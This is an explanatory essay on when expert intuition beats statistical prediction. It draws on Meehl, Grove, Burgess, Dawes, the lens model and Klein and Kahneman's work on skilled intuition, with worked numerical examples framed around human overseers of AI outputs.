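# When expert intuition outperforms statistical prediction, and what that means for people who oversee AI

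## What it means for an expert to add something to a prediction

People can predict an uncertain outcome, such as whether a prisoner will break parole or whether a patient has cancer, in two ways. In clinical judgement, an expert weighs the information in their head, perhaps after discussing it with colleagues. Psychologists use the term for judges, parole boards and admissions committees as well as clinicians. In statistical prediction, which older texts call actuarial or mechanical prediction, a fixed rule or model computes the forecast from recorded data. It may be a points score that a nurse adds up on paper or a large neural network. Researchers have compared the two methods since the 1920s, and the rules and models have usually matched or beaten the experts.

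Expert intuition and statistical prediction differ in how they combine information, not in the kind of information they use. A formula can take in a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn, and a psychologist can interpret a numerical test score intuitively, as Grove and Meehl pointed out in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

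An overseer is a person who can accept, change or block what a model recommends or does, or decide whether anyone uses the model at all. Examples include a doctor who sees a risk score on a screen and an engineer who decides whether a language model is fit for release. Overseers see the model's output and also hold their own view of the case, which may be only a gut feeling, a judgement whose reasons they cannot state. Sometimes the two conflict, and Grove and Meehl rejected the suggestion that overseers should simply use both. If an equation predicts that an applicant called Jones will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts that Jones will do poorly, the school can average the two probabilities, but it must still either admit Jones or not. An override is a person's decision to depart from the model's recommendation.

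### Accuracy, information and the last word

An expert can add something to a model in three senses. The expert may be right more often than the model. The expert's judgement may contain information the model lacks, so that combining it with the model's output would improve the forecast. Or final decisions may be better when the expert has the last word. The same expert, on the same cases, may add something in one sense but not in another, so a study that establishes one may not establish the others.

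Signal is information that improves on the model's forecast. It often comes from private information, which the expert can perceive but the model does not receive, such as how a patient looks. Noise is variation in the expert's judgement that is unrelated to the outcome. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) cites an example in which judges gave longer juvenile sentences after the Louisiana State University football team lost unexpectedly.

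Signal does not guarantee better decisions, because people can misuse it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) expresses the effect of an AI's recommendation as its value to a person who combined it perfectly with their own knowledge, minus a penalty for how the person actually uses it. When the penalty is larger than the value, an informative recommendation makes decisions worse. The same calculation applies when a human's opinion is added to a model's prediction.

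### A thousand patients with the same score

Suppose a risk score gives 1,000 patients the same 10% chance of having a disease, and 100 of them are ill. One doctor talks to all of them and flags 150, of whom 60 are ill. Another doctor flags 150 at random, of whom 15 are ill, the number expected by chance.

| | Ill | Healthy | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor who talked to patients: flag | 60 | 90 | 40% |
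| Doctor who talked to patients: no flag | 40 | 810 | 4.7% |
| Doctor who drew names: flag | 15 | 135 | 10% |
| Doctor who drew names: no flag | 85 | 765 | 10% |

The doctor who talked to the patients is less accurate than a rule that calls nobody ill. That doctor is right about 60 ill patients and 810 healthy ones, or 87% of the total. The rule is right about all 900 healthy patients, or 90% of the total, but it finds no disease. The doctor who drew names is right about 78%.

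However, the first doctor's flags add information that the score lacks. They divide these patients, who all have the same score, into a group with a 40% risk and a group with a 4.7% risk. With the random flags, both groups have a 10% risk, so those flags add no information.

The same table illustrates most of the terms used in medical studies. The base rate is the share of people who have the condition, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the doctor flags, 60 out of 100, or 60%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the doctor does not flag, 810 out of 900, or 90%. A flag on a healthy person is a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate is the remaining 10% of healthy people. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. It measures how many times more likely an ill person is to be flagged than a healthy one. Here it is 60% divided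 by 10%, or 6. For the random flags it is 15% divided by 15%, or 1, which means they do not help distinguish ill people from healthy ones.

A likelihood ratio multiplies the odds. Before the flag, the odds of illness are 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio of 6 raises them to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Among these 1,000 patients, the risk score has an AUC of 0.5 because everyone has the same score, and the first doctor's flags have an AUC of 0.75.

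The sensitivity of 60% and the 40% risk after a flag are easy to confuse. Meehl and Rosen noticed in 1955 that their fellow clinicians tended to treat the chance of a sign given the illness as if it were the chance of the illness given the sign, and *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* later discussed this observation. People who make this mistake in effect ignore the base rate. If the disease affected 1% of patients, a flag from the same doctor would raise the risk only to about 6%.

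How useful the doctor's information appears depends on how predictions are scored. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that statistical rules win the classic comparisons almost by definition, because researchers grade both sides on their average score. Among people with identical data, the best prediction under any such score depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group. Adding the doctor's flag to the data splits the group in two. If the score counts only right and wrong answers, the flag appears useless, because even a 40% risk is below one half and the best prediction is still "not ill" for everybody. Under the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, the error falls from 0.090 to 0.074 when the forecaster replaces 10% for everybody with 40% for flagged people and 4.7% for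 the rest.

Whether this doctor should have the last word depends on how much more harm a missed illness does than a needless treatment. If the hospital treats the patients the doctor flags instead of treating nobody, it changes 150 decisions, 60 for the better and 90 for the worse. That is a loss if both errors are equally harmful, but a gain if a missed illness does more than one and a half times the harm of a needless treatment, which is true of many diseases. Beyond about 20 times the harm, the hospital does best to treat everyone, and the flags stop mattering. Random flags have no such useful range. They beat treating nobody only when a missed illness does more than nine times the harm of a needless treatment, and then treating all 1,000 patients is better still.

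### An expert who sees more and weighs it badly

Alur and colleagues give the general form of the example. Let the outcome be the sum of three parts:

outcome = X + U + error

The model uses only X, while the expert sees both X and U but weighs them crudely. In the simulation accompanying the formula, X varies evenly between −2 and 2 and U between −1 and 1. The model predicts X, which is the best prediction possible from X alone. The expert counts each quantity as +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative, with some random error added. The model's mean squared error is 1.33 and the expert's is 2.67. The best linear rescaling reduces the expert's error only to 1.92.

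This expert is far less accurate than the model by any test. But the expert's forecast contains some information about U, which no algorithm that uses only X can recover. Adding a quarter of the part of the expert's forecast that X cannot explain to the model's forecast reduces the mean squared error from 1.33 to about 1.21. An expert who noticed only the sign of X would also be less accurate than the model, but would have nothing to add to it. Telling these two experts apart requires checking whether each one's forecasts still track the outcome among cases with the same X. Alur and colleagues turned that check into a statistical test and tried it on emergency doctors.

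In practice X and U are rarely so separate. A doctor may flag a patient because of a test result that the model has already used. If the doctor then treats the model's answer and their own impression as independent evidence, they make an error that Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect. With the numbers from the worked example, if the model has already taken the doctor's sign into account and reports 40%, a doctor who applies the likelihood ratio of 6 again arrives at 80%.

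It also matters whether anyone knows how good the extra opinion is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who knows the quality of their own forecasts but not of an AI's. If the person knew the AI's quality, any non-redundant information would help. Without that knowledge, they can be sure of a gain only under tighter conditions. It is enough that the AI's forecasts have some minimum link to the truth and that the two sets of errors do not rise and fall together. If the errors do move together, their overlap has to stay below that minimum link multiplied by the share of the person's variation that is error. The case for listening to the AI therefore gets stronger as the person's forecasts get worse, which Byun and Wilder describe as a move towards automation. When they compared forecasts by people and by language models on real questions,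 the errors were positively correlated, which is the harder case. The algebra does not depend on which forecaster is human, so a hospital that cannot tell whether its doctor's flags find 60 ill patients or 15 has the same problem with the roles reversed.

### The broken leg

The best-known defence of overriding a formula comes from Paul Meehl, himself a leading advocate of formulas. In his 1954 book, Meehl imagined a sociologist with an equation that predicts who will go to the cinema. The equation gives Professor X a 0.84 probability of going on Friday night. Then the sociologist learns that Professor X broke a thigh bone a few days ago and is immobile in a hip cast. Nobody would stick with 0.84. A broken-leg cue is a rare, decisive fact that the formula doesn't include. People who build formulas leave such facts out because each is too uncommon to study. Grove and Meehl grant, however,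 that many different rare facts could together affect a sizeable group of cases.

The likelihood ratio shows how strong a cue must be to reverse a prediction. A 0.84 probability of going out means odds of a little over 5 to 1, so a fact has to be more than 5 times as common among people who stay at home as among those who go out before staying at home becomes more likely. A hip cast easily exceeds that ratio. In the example of the 1,000 patients, the odds against illness are 9 to 1 and the doctor's flag has a ratio of 6, so the flag is good evidence of illness but not enough to make illness more likely than not. The closer a well-calibrated model's probability is to 0 or 1, the stronger the private information has to be to reverse its prediction.

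Few of the facts that lead experts to override a formula are as clear as a hip cast. Grove and Meehl say the example is convincing because of two near-certainties: anyone can confirm the cast by looking, and everyone knows what it does to a person's mobility. A parole board member who senses that a prisoner's remorse is insincere has no such certainty. The impression may be wrong, and its connection with reoffending is uncertain even if the impression is right. The habit of overriding persists because experts remember the cases in which they would have saved the formula from a mistake and forget those in which they would have spoiled a correct answer. In the 1954 book, quoted by Recht, Meehl replies to the clinician who insists that this case is an exception: "Why should we care whether you think this one is different". Meehl would accept only a count of how often the clinician had been right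 when saying so.

Grove and Meehl point out that when an expert and a formula agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If experts were right in most of those cases, they would be more accurate than the formula overall. They seldom are, so their departures from the formula are seldom right more often than wrong.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a version of this for a person who sees an AI's answer and then decides. If the AI is the more accurate of the two and the person never rejects an answer on which both agree, the final decisions are more accurate than either alone exactly when the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. Sometimes catching a real broken leg is not enough to achieve this improvement over both, which is known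 as complementarity.

Researchers tested the idea on seven sets of clinical data, five of them with a simulated AI, in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final choice. Three showed complementarity, meaning that the final choices were more accurate than either the clinicians' unaided diagnoses or the AI's answers. Radiologists reading knee scans kept their own diagnosis over the AI's 440 times and were right in 202 of those cases. Their final accuracy was 77%, below the AI's 80%. Endoscopists judging video clips of the bowel kept their own diagnosis over the AI's 1,205 times and were right in 954. Their final accuracy was 80%, compared with 77% unaided and 73% for the AI. In all three data sets that showed complementarity, however, the clinicians were more accurate than the AI before they saw its answer. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and overriding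 it did more harm than good.

These counts treat every error as equally bad, which the hospital with the 1,000 patients would not. They also combine all disagreements, and Grove and Meehl saw that this could hide a few sound broken-leg overrides among the many disagreements that arise only because experts weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next. Forbidding overrides would then lose the sound ones without making the expert any more consistent. Grove and Meehl advised letting experts depart from the formula, but only for clear-cut reasons and with a high threshold. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this.

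## Clinical psychologists and parole boards against formulas

The earliest known comparison of experts with a formula comes from Illinois. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess, working with the state's parole board, listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of offence, past offences and whether he had ever held a job. Burgess gave 1 point for each fact that experts considered favourable and 0 for each unfavourable one, and added up the points. Nobody tuned the score to the data, so, as Grove and Meehl point out, it was unlikely to look better than it was by fitting chance patterns in the sample.

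Recht reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts committed another crime, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five did. Prison psychiatrists had also classed prisoners as likely to violate parole, unlikely to, or uncertain. Burgess predicted success for any man with at least ten favourable facts.

| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
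|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |

The score did about as well as the better psychiatrist in each column, and neither psychiatrist did that well in both. Of the men whom the first psychiatrist expected to violate parole, seven in ten did not. The psychiatrists also had the advantage of being able to leave hard cases undecided, which they did for a sizeable share of the men, while the score made a prediction for everyone. Still, about half of the men it marked as likely violators did not violate parole.

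Accounts of the study differ. Recht describes 1,000 men and two psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl report three psychiatrists and 3,000 men, 1,000 from each of three prisons. They attribute the smaller total to an error in Meehl's 1954 book. They also say the psychiatrists were slightly better than the formula at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure.

### Meehl's conditions and the first twenty studies

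Meehl's book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, turned scattered results like this one into a general question and set conditions for answering it fairly. The possible outcomes had to be few and easy to check, such as whether a parolee reoffends. The expert and the formula had to use the same information, which could include an interviewer's written impressions, and be judged by the same count of successes and failures. Meehl excluded open-ended questions from the comparison and considered clinicians indispensable for answering them.

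Researchers often broke the second condition in the clinicians' favour. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both, plus other test scores, an eight-page form about the student's life, an earlier interviewer's notes and an interview of their own. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) give the results as correlations, where 0 means predictions and outcomes are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly. The equation reached 0.70 for women and 0.45 for men, compared with 0.69 and 0.35 for the counsellors.

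The gap was wider in a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia. Wittman rated 343 patients on 30 items and added up the ratings with weights set by judgement, while the psychiatric staff met to predict the same patients' progress. The scale was right about roughly 81% of the patients and the psychiatrists about 45%, even though the staff also judged the outcomes, which probably made their predictions look more accurate. Many of the 30 items were themselves psychiatric impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character, so much of the scale's success came from the clinicians' skill as observers, but they were weak at combining their observations into a prediction.

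Meehl found about 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. The Association for Psychological Science's profile *Paul Meehl* counts 11 wins for statistics, eight ties and one win for the clinicians. Grove and Meehl later reclassified the clinicians' win as a tie because of a statistical error in the original study. In *Seer over Sign* (1965), Meehl accepted another study as a win for clinicians, but the psychologist Lewis Goldberg disputed it. Thirty years later, Grove and Meehl still knew of no clear, replicated example of clinicians outperforming statistics.

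### What the meta-analyses counted

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies on a common scale. Grove and four colleagues published the most cited one on this question in 2000, and Grove and Meehl had described its design and main results in 1996. The team looked for every study in English since the 1920s that compared human and mechanical predictions of health or behaviour. They found 136, on subjects from parole violation and psychiatric diagnosis to business failure and football results.

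The team discarded studies in which the clinicians' and the formula's predictions were about different people, since one group might have been easier to predict, and studies in which the formula used information the clinician lacked. In most of the remaining studies, the clinician had all the information the formula used and more, which could explain why a clinician did better than the formula but not why one did worse.

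Many studies contained several comparisons, so the team took the median difference within each study and called it substantial if it reached 0.1 on their common scale. That is the difference between hit rates of 60% and 50%, or between correlations of 0.57 and 0.50. A five-point lead around the middle of the range counted as a tie, so Recht's threshold of five percentage points is correct only near the ends, for instance when one method is right 90% of the time and the other 95%.

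By this standard, the formula was more accurate in 63 studies, about as accurate as the clinician in 65, and less accurate in eight. (The 1996 summary gives 64, 64 and eight.) Grove and Meehl count the ties in favour of the formula because it costs less. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as a supervised clerk applying a formula. Cost is a good reason to replace clinicians with a formula. It matters less to an overseer who already has a formula and is deciding whether to consult an expert as well, because an expert who is only as accurate as the formula may still add useful information.

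The eight exceptions offer little guidance about where that might happen. Finding areas in which clinicians excel was one of the main aims of the meta-analysis, and the results disappointed its authors. The eight studies came from different fields, did not over-represent any type of clinician and had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attributed them to a mix of chance and the clinicians' extra information. The role of extra information is hard to assess, because clinicians also had it in most of the studies where they did not beat the formula. Clinicians' experience and training made almost no difference to how they did against the formula.

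Clinicians in the 2000 meta-analysis fell further behind the formula when they had interview data. Meehl (1955) had already joked in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook* that the first rule for predicting what a patient will do seemed to be "carefully to avoid talking to him". Kuncel and colleagues suggest one reason, which is that people who assess job candidates may give too much weight to aspects of personality and demeanour that have no bearing on later performance. Interviews supply many vivid impressions of this kind, and if an assessor lets them displace a reliable fact, such as past grades, the prediction gets worse even though the assessor knows more.

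Later meta-analyses reached similar results in narrower fields. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) gathered 67 studies of mental health predictions. In the most rigorous group, which contained 48 comparisons, they found statistical methods 13% more accurate than clinicians. According to Recht, the statistical method did better in 52% of those comparisons, the two were about equal in 38%, and the clinician did better in 10%.

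Kuncel and colleagues studied hiring and university admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. They matched the information available to the expert and the formula as closely as they could, and never allowed the formula more than the expert had. The experts knew the jobs and organisations involved.

| Outcome | Formula's correlation with outcome | Experts' correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|
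| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic success | 0.47 | 0.46 |

These figures somewhat overstate the formulas' advantage, because weights that fit one group of applicants work less well on the next. When Kuncel and colleagues applied the strictest correction for this, the formula's lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not do better on either. Before any correction, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 individual samples. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 students by Robertson and Hall, in which faculty ratings had a correlation of 0.74 and the formula 0.54. The faculty had a further record of the students' achievement that the formula did not use. An expert would need this kind of advantage to beat a formula, but with so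 few students, chance may account for much of the gap.

### Why a crude formula beats its own author

Experts who combine facts in their heads give the facts the wrong weights. They also apply those weights differently from one case to the next, an error that is easy to underestimate.

Suppose that 40% of prisoners with identical records violate parole. A rule that predicts 40% for each of them has a Brier score of 0.24, the lowest that any single forecast can achieve for this group. A parole officer believes the risk is about 50%, but predicts 30% for half of the prisoners and 70% for the other half, for reasons unrelated to the prisoners. The officer's Brier score is 0.29. Replacing every forecast with the officer's average of 50% would improve the score to 0.25. This would remove four fifths of the avoidable error by eliminating the officer's inconsistency, even though the 50% estimate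 is still wrong.

Goldberg demonstrated this effect in 1970 with 29 clinicians who had judged whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their profiles on a personality questionnaire. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted an equation, a weighted sum of the test scores, to predict that clinician's ratings. Goldberg did not use the patients' real diagnoses to fit the equations, yet every equation matched those diagnoses better than the clinician it modelled. The improvements were small, but Grove and Meehl cite a 1981 review by Camerer in which the result held in 15 studies of various tasks.

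The psychologist Robyn Dawes then asked how much the clinicians' weights had contributed. In 1974 Dawes and Corrigan found that equations with randomly chosen weights did as well as equations modelled on the judges. Dawes argued in 1979 that even "improper" linear models, whose weights aren't optimised, predict well. The main requirement is that each weight has the right sign, so that a better school record, for example, raises the predicted grade. Useful predictors often overlap, so different weighted sums of them tend to rank people similarly. Careful weighting still helps somewhat, since the formulas with fitted weights did best in the 2000 meta-analysis. But Dawes's result shows that a very simple formula can compete with an expert, and it explains why Burgess did so well by counting.

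Practice and feedback have not closed the gap between clinicians and formulas. In a 1965 experiment, Goldberg told judges immediately whether each of 861 diagnoses was correct, and they were still much less accurate than an equation that gave equal weight to four scores. Grove and Meehl conclude from the wider evidence that feedback, when it helps at all, raises weaker clinicians to the level of the better ones but does not make the better ones more accurate than the formula. Psychologists who study fire commanders and nurses have since worked out when experience produces reliable intuition.

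Clinicians who reason from a theory of the individual patient fall short for another reason. A theory can predict behaviour only if it is nearly complete and the clinician can measure the things it refers to. It must also account for events that have not happened yet, such as a lost job or a new friend. Predicting with a formula based on past cases is easier, because such events had already affected the people in those cases, and the recorded failure rate includes the effects of those events.

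### Measuring what a judge adds: the lens model

Goldberg's result leaves open the possibility that some of a judge's departures from their usual weights are insights. The lens model, which grew out of work by the psychologist Egon Brunswik in the 1950s, separates these insights from mere inconsistency. It treats the judge as someone who looks at an uncertain outcome through a set of cues, such as test scores. A researcher fits two linear equations to the same cues, one to predict the outcome and one to predict the judge's forecasts. The judge's accuracy then splits into two parts:

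accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- Accuracy is the correlation between the judge's forecasts and the outcome.
- Re, or environmental predictability, is the correlation between the best linear equation's predictions and the outcome.
- Rs, or cognitive control, is the correlation between the judge's forecasts and the equation fitted to them. It is 1 for a judge who applies the same weights every time.
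- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two equations. It is 1 if the judge's usual weights lead to the same ranking as the best weights.
- C is the correlation between what the two equations fail to explain. It is positive if the judge tends to go above their usual forecast in the cases where the outcome also turns out higher than the best equation predicts.

C therefore measures the judge's signal. If Rs is low and C is zero, the judge's departures from the usual weights are noise.

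For a judge with good weights and moderate consistency, G might be 0.9 and Re and Rs both 0.7. If C is 0.1, the first part of the sum is 0.44 and the second 0.05, for an accuracy of 0.49. About a tenth of that accuracy comes from knowledge that the linear equations miss. The equation fitted to the judge has an accuracy of G × Re, or 0.63, because it applies the judge's weights with perfect consistency. The judge would need a C above 0.37 to do better than this equation.

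A much smaller C is enough for the judge's forecast to improve on the best equation when the two are combined. With the same numbers, the best equation alone has an accuracy of 0.70. Adding the judge's forecast with the right weight raises this to 0.704 if C is 0.1 and to 0.73 if C is 0.3. So a judge can be much less accurate than their own model and still have some useful information, although the gain when C is 0.1 would hardly justify the judge's time.

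Kuncel and colleagues summarise Karelaia and Hogarth's 2008 meta-analysis of lens model studies as finding that C is typically zero or very small. This is strong evidence against the idea that experts see subtle patterns in data that a simple weighted sum would miss. It is weaker evidence about whether experts benefit from private information. Goldberg's clinicians worked from test profiles alone, so they could get a positive C only by combining the scores in some cleverer, non-linear way. A doctor who examines a patient could also get one by using facts that the equation leaves out, but a study in which judges see only the equation's cues cannot measure that benefit.

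### Recht's derivation

Recht's claim that statistical rules win almost by definition rests on a short derivation. Each person has an outcome y, which is 1 if, say, they violate parole and 0 if they don't. A forecaster sees recorded data x about each person and makes a prediction p, and a scoring rule chosen in advance assigns the prediction a penalty S(p, y). The forecaster's result is the average penalty over all N people.

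The first step is to require the same prediction for everyone with the same data. People then fall into groups, one for each possible record x. Let n be the number of people in a group and q the share of them who violate parole. The second step is to add up the penalties group by group:

average penalty = sum over all groups of (n / N) × [q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)]

The third step is to choose the p for each group that minimizes the expression in square brackets. Apart from p, that expression contains only the penalty rule and q, so the best prediction for a person depends only on how often the outcome occurs among people with identical data. Under the Brier score, where the penalty is (p − y)², the best prediction is q.

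The algebra is correct, and it explains why inconsistency never improves predictions under these conditions. The parole officer who wavered between 30% and 70% was treating identical records differently. But the derivation's best predictions require already knowing all the outcomes. A real formula has to estimate each q from past cases and assume that future cases will resemble them. Recht warns that this assumption often fails because populations change, and that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades after losing their accuracy. Grove and Meehl are less worried. They recommend periodic checks, but point out that social change can also make a clinician's experience misleading, and that rough weights still work well after moderate changes.

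Burgess's 21 yes-or-no facts also allow more than two million different records, and he had 3,000 men, so almost no record could have had enough men with it to give a reliable rate. He avoided this problem by treating all men with the same total as alike, which the derivation does not justify. A psychiatrist might in principle have guessed the true rates better than the points score did, and only an empirical comparison could rule that out. The claim that statistics wins "almost by definition" therefore applies to an ideal rule, not to any particular formula.

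For an overseer, the most important condition in Recht's derivation is that the expert and the formula have the same data. If the expert also sees a fact that nobody recorded, that fact splits the groups further, as the doctor's flags split the 1,000 patients, and the best achievable score can only improve or stay the same. The derivation favours a formula for combining the facts, but anyone who accepts it should also want the expert's extra fact included in the data.

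It also cannot explain the many studies in which clinicians had more data than the formula and still failed to beat it. In those studies, poor weighting and inconsistency must have reduced the clinicians' accuracy at least as much as the additional facts improved it. Those facts might still have been valuable if they were weighted better and more consistently.

For male students in Sarbin's study, the equation's predictions correlated 0.45 with grades and the counsellors' 0.35. The equation was more accurate, but that doesn't show whether adding the counsellors' predictions would improve on it, which depends on how similar the two sets of predictions were. If they correlated 0.78 with each other, the counsellors added nothing. If they correlated 0.6, the best weighted combination would reach a correlation of 0.46 with grades, and if they correlated 0.4, it would reach 0.49. In the last case,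 a college that dismissed its counsellors would give up a real improvement in its predictions.

### When to use one's head

Meehl argued in *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957) that people must use their own judgment when no formula exists, which was usually the case at the time. When a formula exists and disagrees with them, he thought they should override it if the reason is as clear as a broken leg, but otherwise very seldom.

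Clinicians who want more freedom than this often say they would override the formula only when they feel sure. Researchers have since gathered the kind of evidence Meehl demanded from them. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* combines 36 studies from 1970 to 2011, in which 1,485 clinicians made judgements about mental health and rated their confidence in them. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.15, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.24.

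A correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy is better than nothing, and better than many psychologists had assumed, but it gives little reason to let clinicians override a formula. If clinicians are right in half of their judgements and feel sure about half of them, this correlation means that they are right 57.5% of the time when they feel sure and 42.5% when they do not. If a formula is right in 65% of the cases about which they feel sure, letting them override it in those cases would lower the number of correct predictions.

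## Fire commanders, neonatal nurses and the conditions for skilled intuition

Many of the experts who lost to formulas were predicting events months or years away, such as a student's grades or a prisoner's return to crime. Other professionals find out within minutes or hours whether they were right. The psychologist Gary Klein studied such people, starting in the 1980s with fire commanders, who rarely have time to list and compare their options.

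### How fire commanders decide

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed fire commanders about decisions they had made at fires and published the results in 1986. Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the commanders usually thought of only one option, although the researchers had expected them to save time by comparing only two.

Klein called the process recognition-primed decision making. The commander first recognises the fire as similar to others, drawing on patterns learned over more than a decade of fighting fires and thinking about them. This brings a plausible action to mind. The commander then imagines carrying it out in this building and looks for problems, adjusting the plan if necessary. If no easy adjustment works, the commander does the same with the next most plausible action. The commander gives the order for the first plan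 that seems workable, which means the commander may never consider a better one. Researchers have since found the same process in military command, system design and the management of offshore oil installations.

The model draws heavily on chess research. Chase and Simon estimated in 1973 that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces on sight. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes one of their experiments, in which masters who glanced at a board recalled positions from real games better than novices did, but had no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Simon later wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

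Chess masters have ratings that show how often they beat other rated players. Fire commanders have nothing comparable, so researchers in Klein's field usually rely on colleagues to identify the experts. Larrick and Feiler want a stricter test that requires experts to show better performance they can reproduce. They point out that an astrologer can reason consistently, even eloquently, about the stars without predicting anything. Klein's interviews are good evidence of how experienced commanders decide, but they don't measure how often those decisions are right.

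### What the neonatal nurses noticed

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew. The researchers then used cognitive task analysis, taking the nurses through specific incidents in detail to work out which cues they had noticed. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse relying on experience with adults would have misread them. Crandall and Gamblian confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and used them in a training programme.

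*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995), a later study, describes such cues in more detail, using interviews with 19 nurses about necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel infection that kills 20–40% of the babies who develop it. Its early signs are hard to interpret because most are likely to appear at some point in any baby's stay. Nursing textbooks often listed the signs without separating early from late ones, and mostly described the abdomen and digestion. The nurses also watched the baby's colour, activity, breathing and general look, and checked each sign against that baby's own history.

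Much of what had looked like the nurses' gut feeling was a set of cues that nobody had written down. Militello condensed their approach into three rules. One or two early digestive signs, such as a swelling belly, make an experienced nurse suspicious. Two or more of these plus signs of infection usually lead the nurse to notify a doctor or the nurse in charge. Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, calls for immediate attention. A new nurse could follow these rules from a card, and a programmer could turn them into an alert.

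Researchers choose the cases in a way that weakens this evidence. Militello's interviewers began by asking each nurse for an incident in which the nurse had suspected the disease and the guess "turned out to be correct". Suppose that 20 of 500 babies develop an infection. One nurse worries about 50 babies, 12 of whom are infected. Another worries about 300, of whom 12 are infected, the number expected by chance. Each nurse can tell an interviewer 12 true stories about sensing an infection early. But the first nurse is 7.6 times as likely to worry about an infected baby as about an uninfected one, which is a likelihood ratio of 7.6. The second nurse's ratio is 1, so that nurse's worry does not help predict infection.

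Militello went on to ask about wrong hunches and missed cases, but the published results group the cues by how worried the nurse was, not by whether the baby turned out to have the disease. They therefore cannot show which cues distinguish sick babies from healthy ones. Interviews like these are a good way to find candidate cues, but learning whether a cue is valid requires recording it for every baby before the outcome is known.

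### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had spent decades studying errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had spent his career studying its successes. They expected to disagree when they wrote their joint article, but they agreed on two conditions under which an expert's intuition is likely to be skilled. The environment must offer valid cues, which are observable features reliably related to the outcome. The expert must also have had enough practice to learn these cues, with quick, unambiguous feedback.

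The expert doesn't need to name the cues, just as a child can recognise a dog without saying how, but the cues have to exist. A building that is about to collapse probably gives some warning, and so does a baby who will soon be visibly ill. Public information probably contains no such cues to future share prices, because traders would already have acted on them. An environment can have valid cues and still be uncertain. Good poker players, for example, lose many hands, but skill improves their results over time.

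People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if its feedback is accurate and wicked if its feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. Each hunch that came true gave him more reason to trust his intuition.

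In 1992 James Shanteau compared professions in which researchers had found expertise with professions in which experienced people performed poorly. The first list included livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, grain inspectors and insurance analysts. The second included stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The professions on the first list tended to have predictable outcomes, plenty of practice and good feedback. Shanteau also thought it helped to judge something that stays the same, such as a grain sample, rather than something that changes, such as a patient. Meehl and later researchers compared several of the professions on the second list with formulas. Admissions officers get one-sided feedback, because they never see how rejected applicants would have done.

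Kahneman and Klein concede that it is not always easy to determine whether an environment has valid cues. If the only evidence that a field lacks valid cues is that its experts fail, the theory explains their failure but could not have predicted it. Even good conditions may not be enough to produce skill. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn but were swayed by players' appearance and paid too little attention to facts that mattered.

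Meeting both conditions also does not guarantee that an expert will beat a formula. Kahneman and Klein note that experienced clinicians may predict better than novices and still do worse than a simple equation. They argue that algorithms have a clear advantage at both extremes of predictability. When cues are weak, algorithms detect them more reliably and use them more consistently. When the environment is almost perfectly predictable, as in an airport's automatic transport system, people make mistakes because their attention sometimes lapses.

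Between these extremes, skilled intuition has a better chance of matching an algorithm, and often no good algorithm is available. Building one requires a suitable list of variables, a measurable outcome, many similar past cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that will not soon change. These requirements are unlikely to all be met for the decisions a fire commander makes at a burning warehouse.

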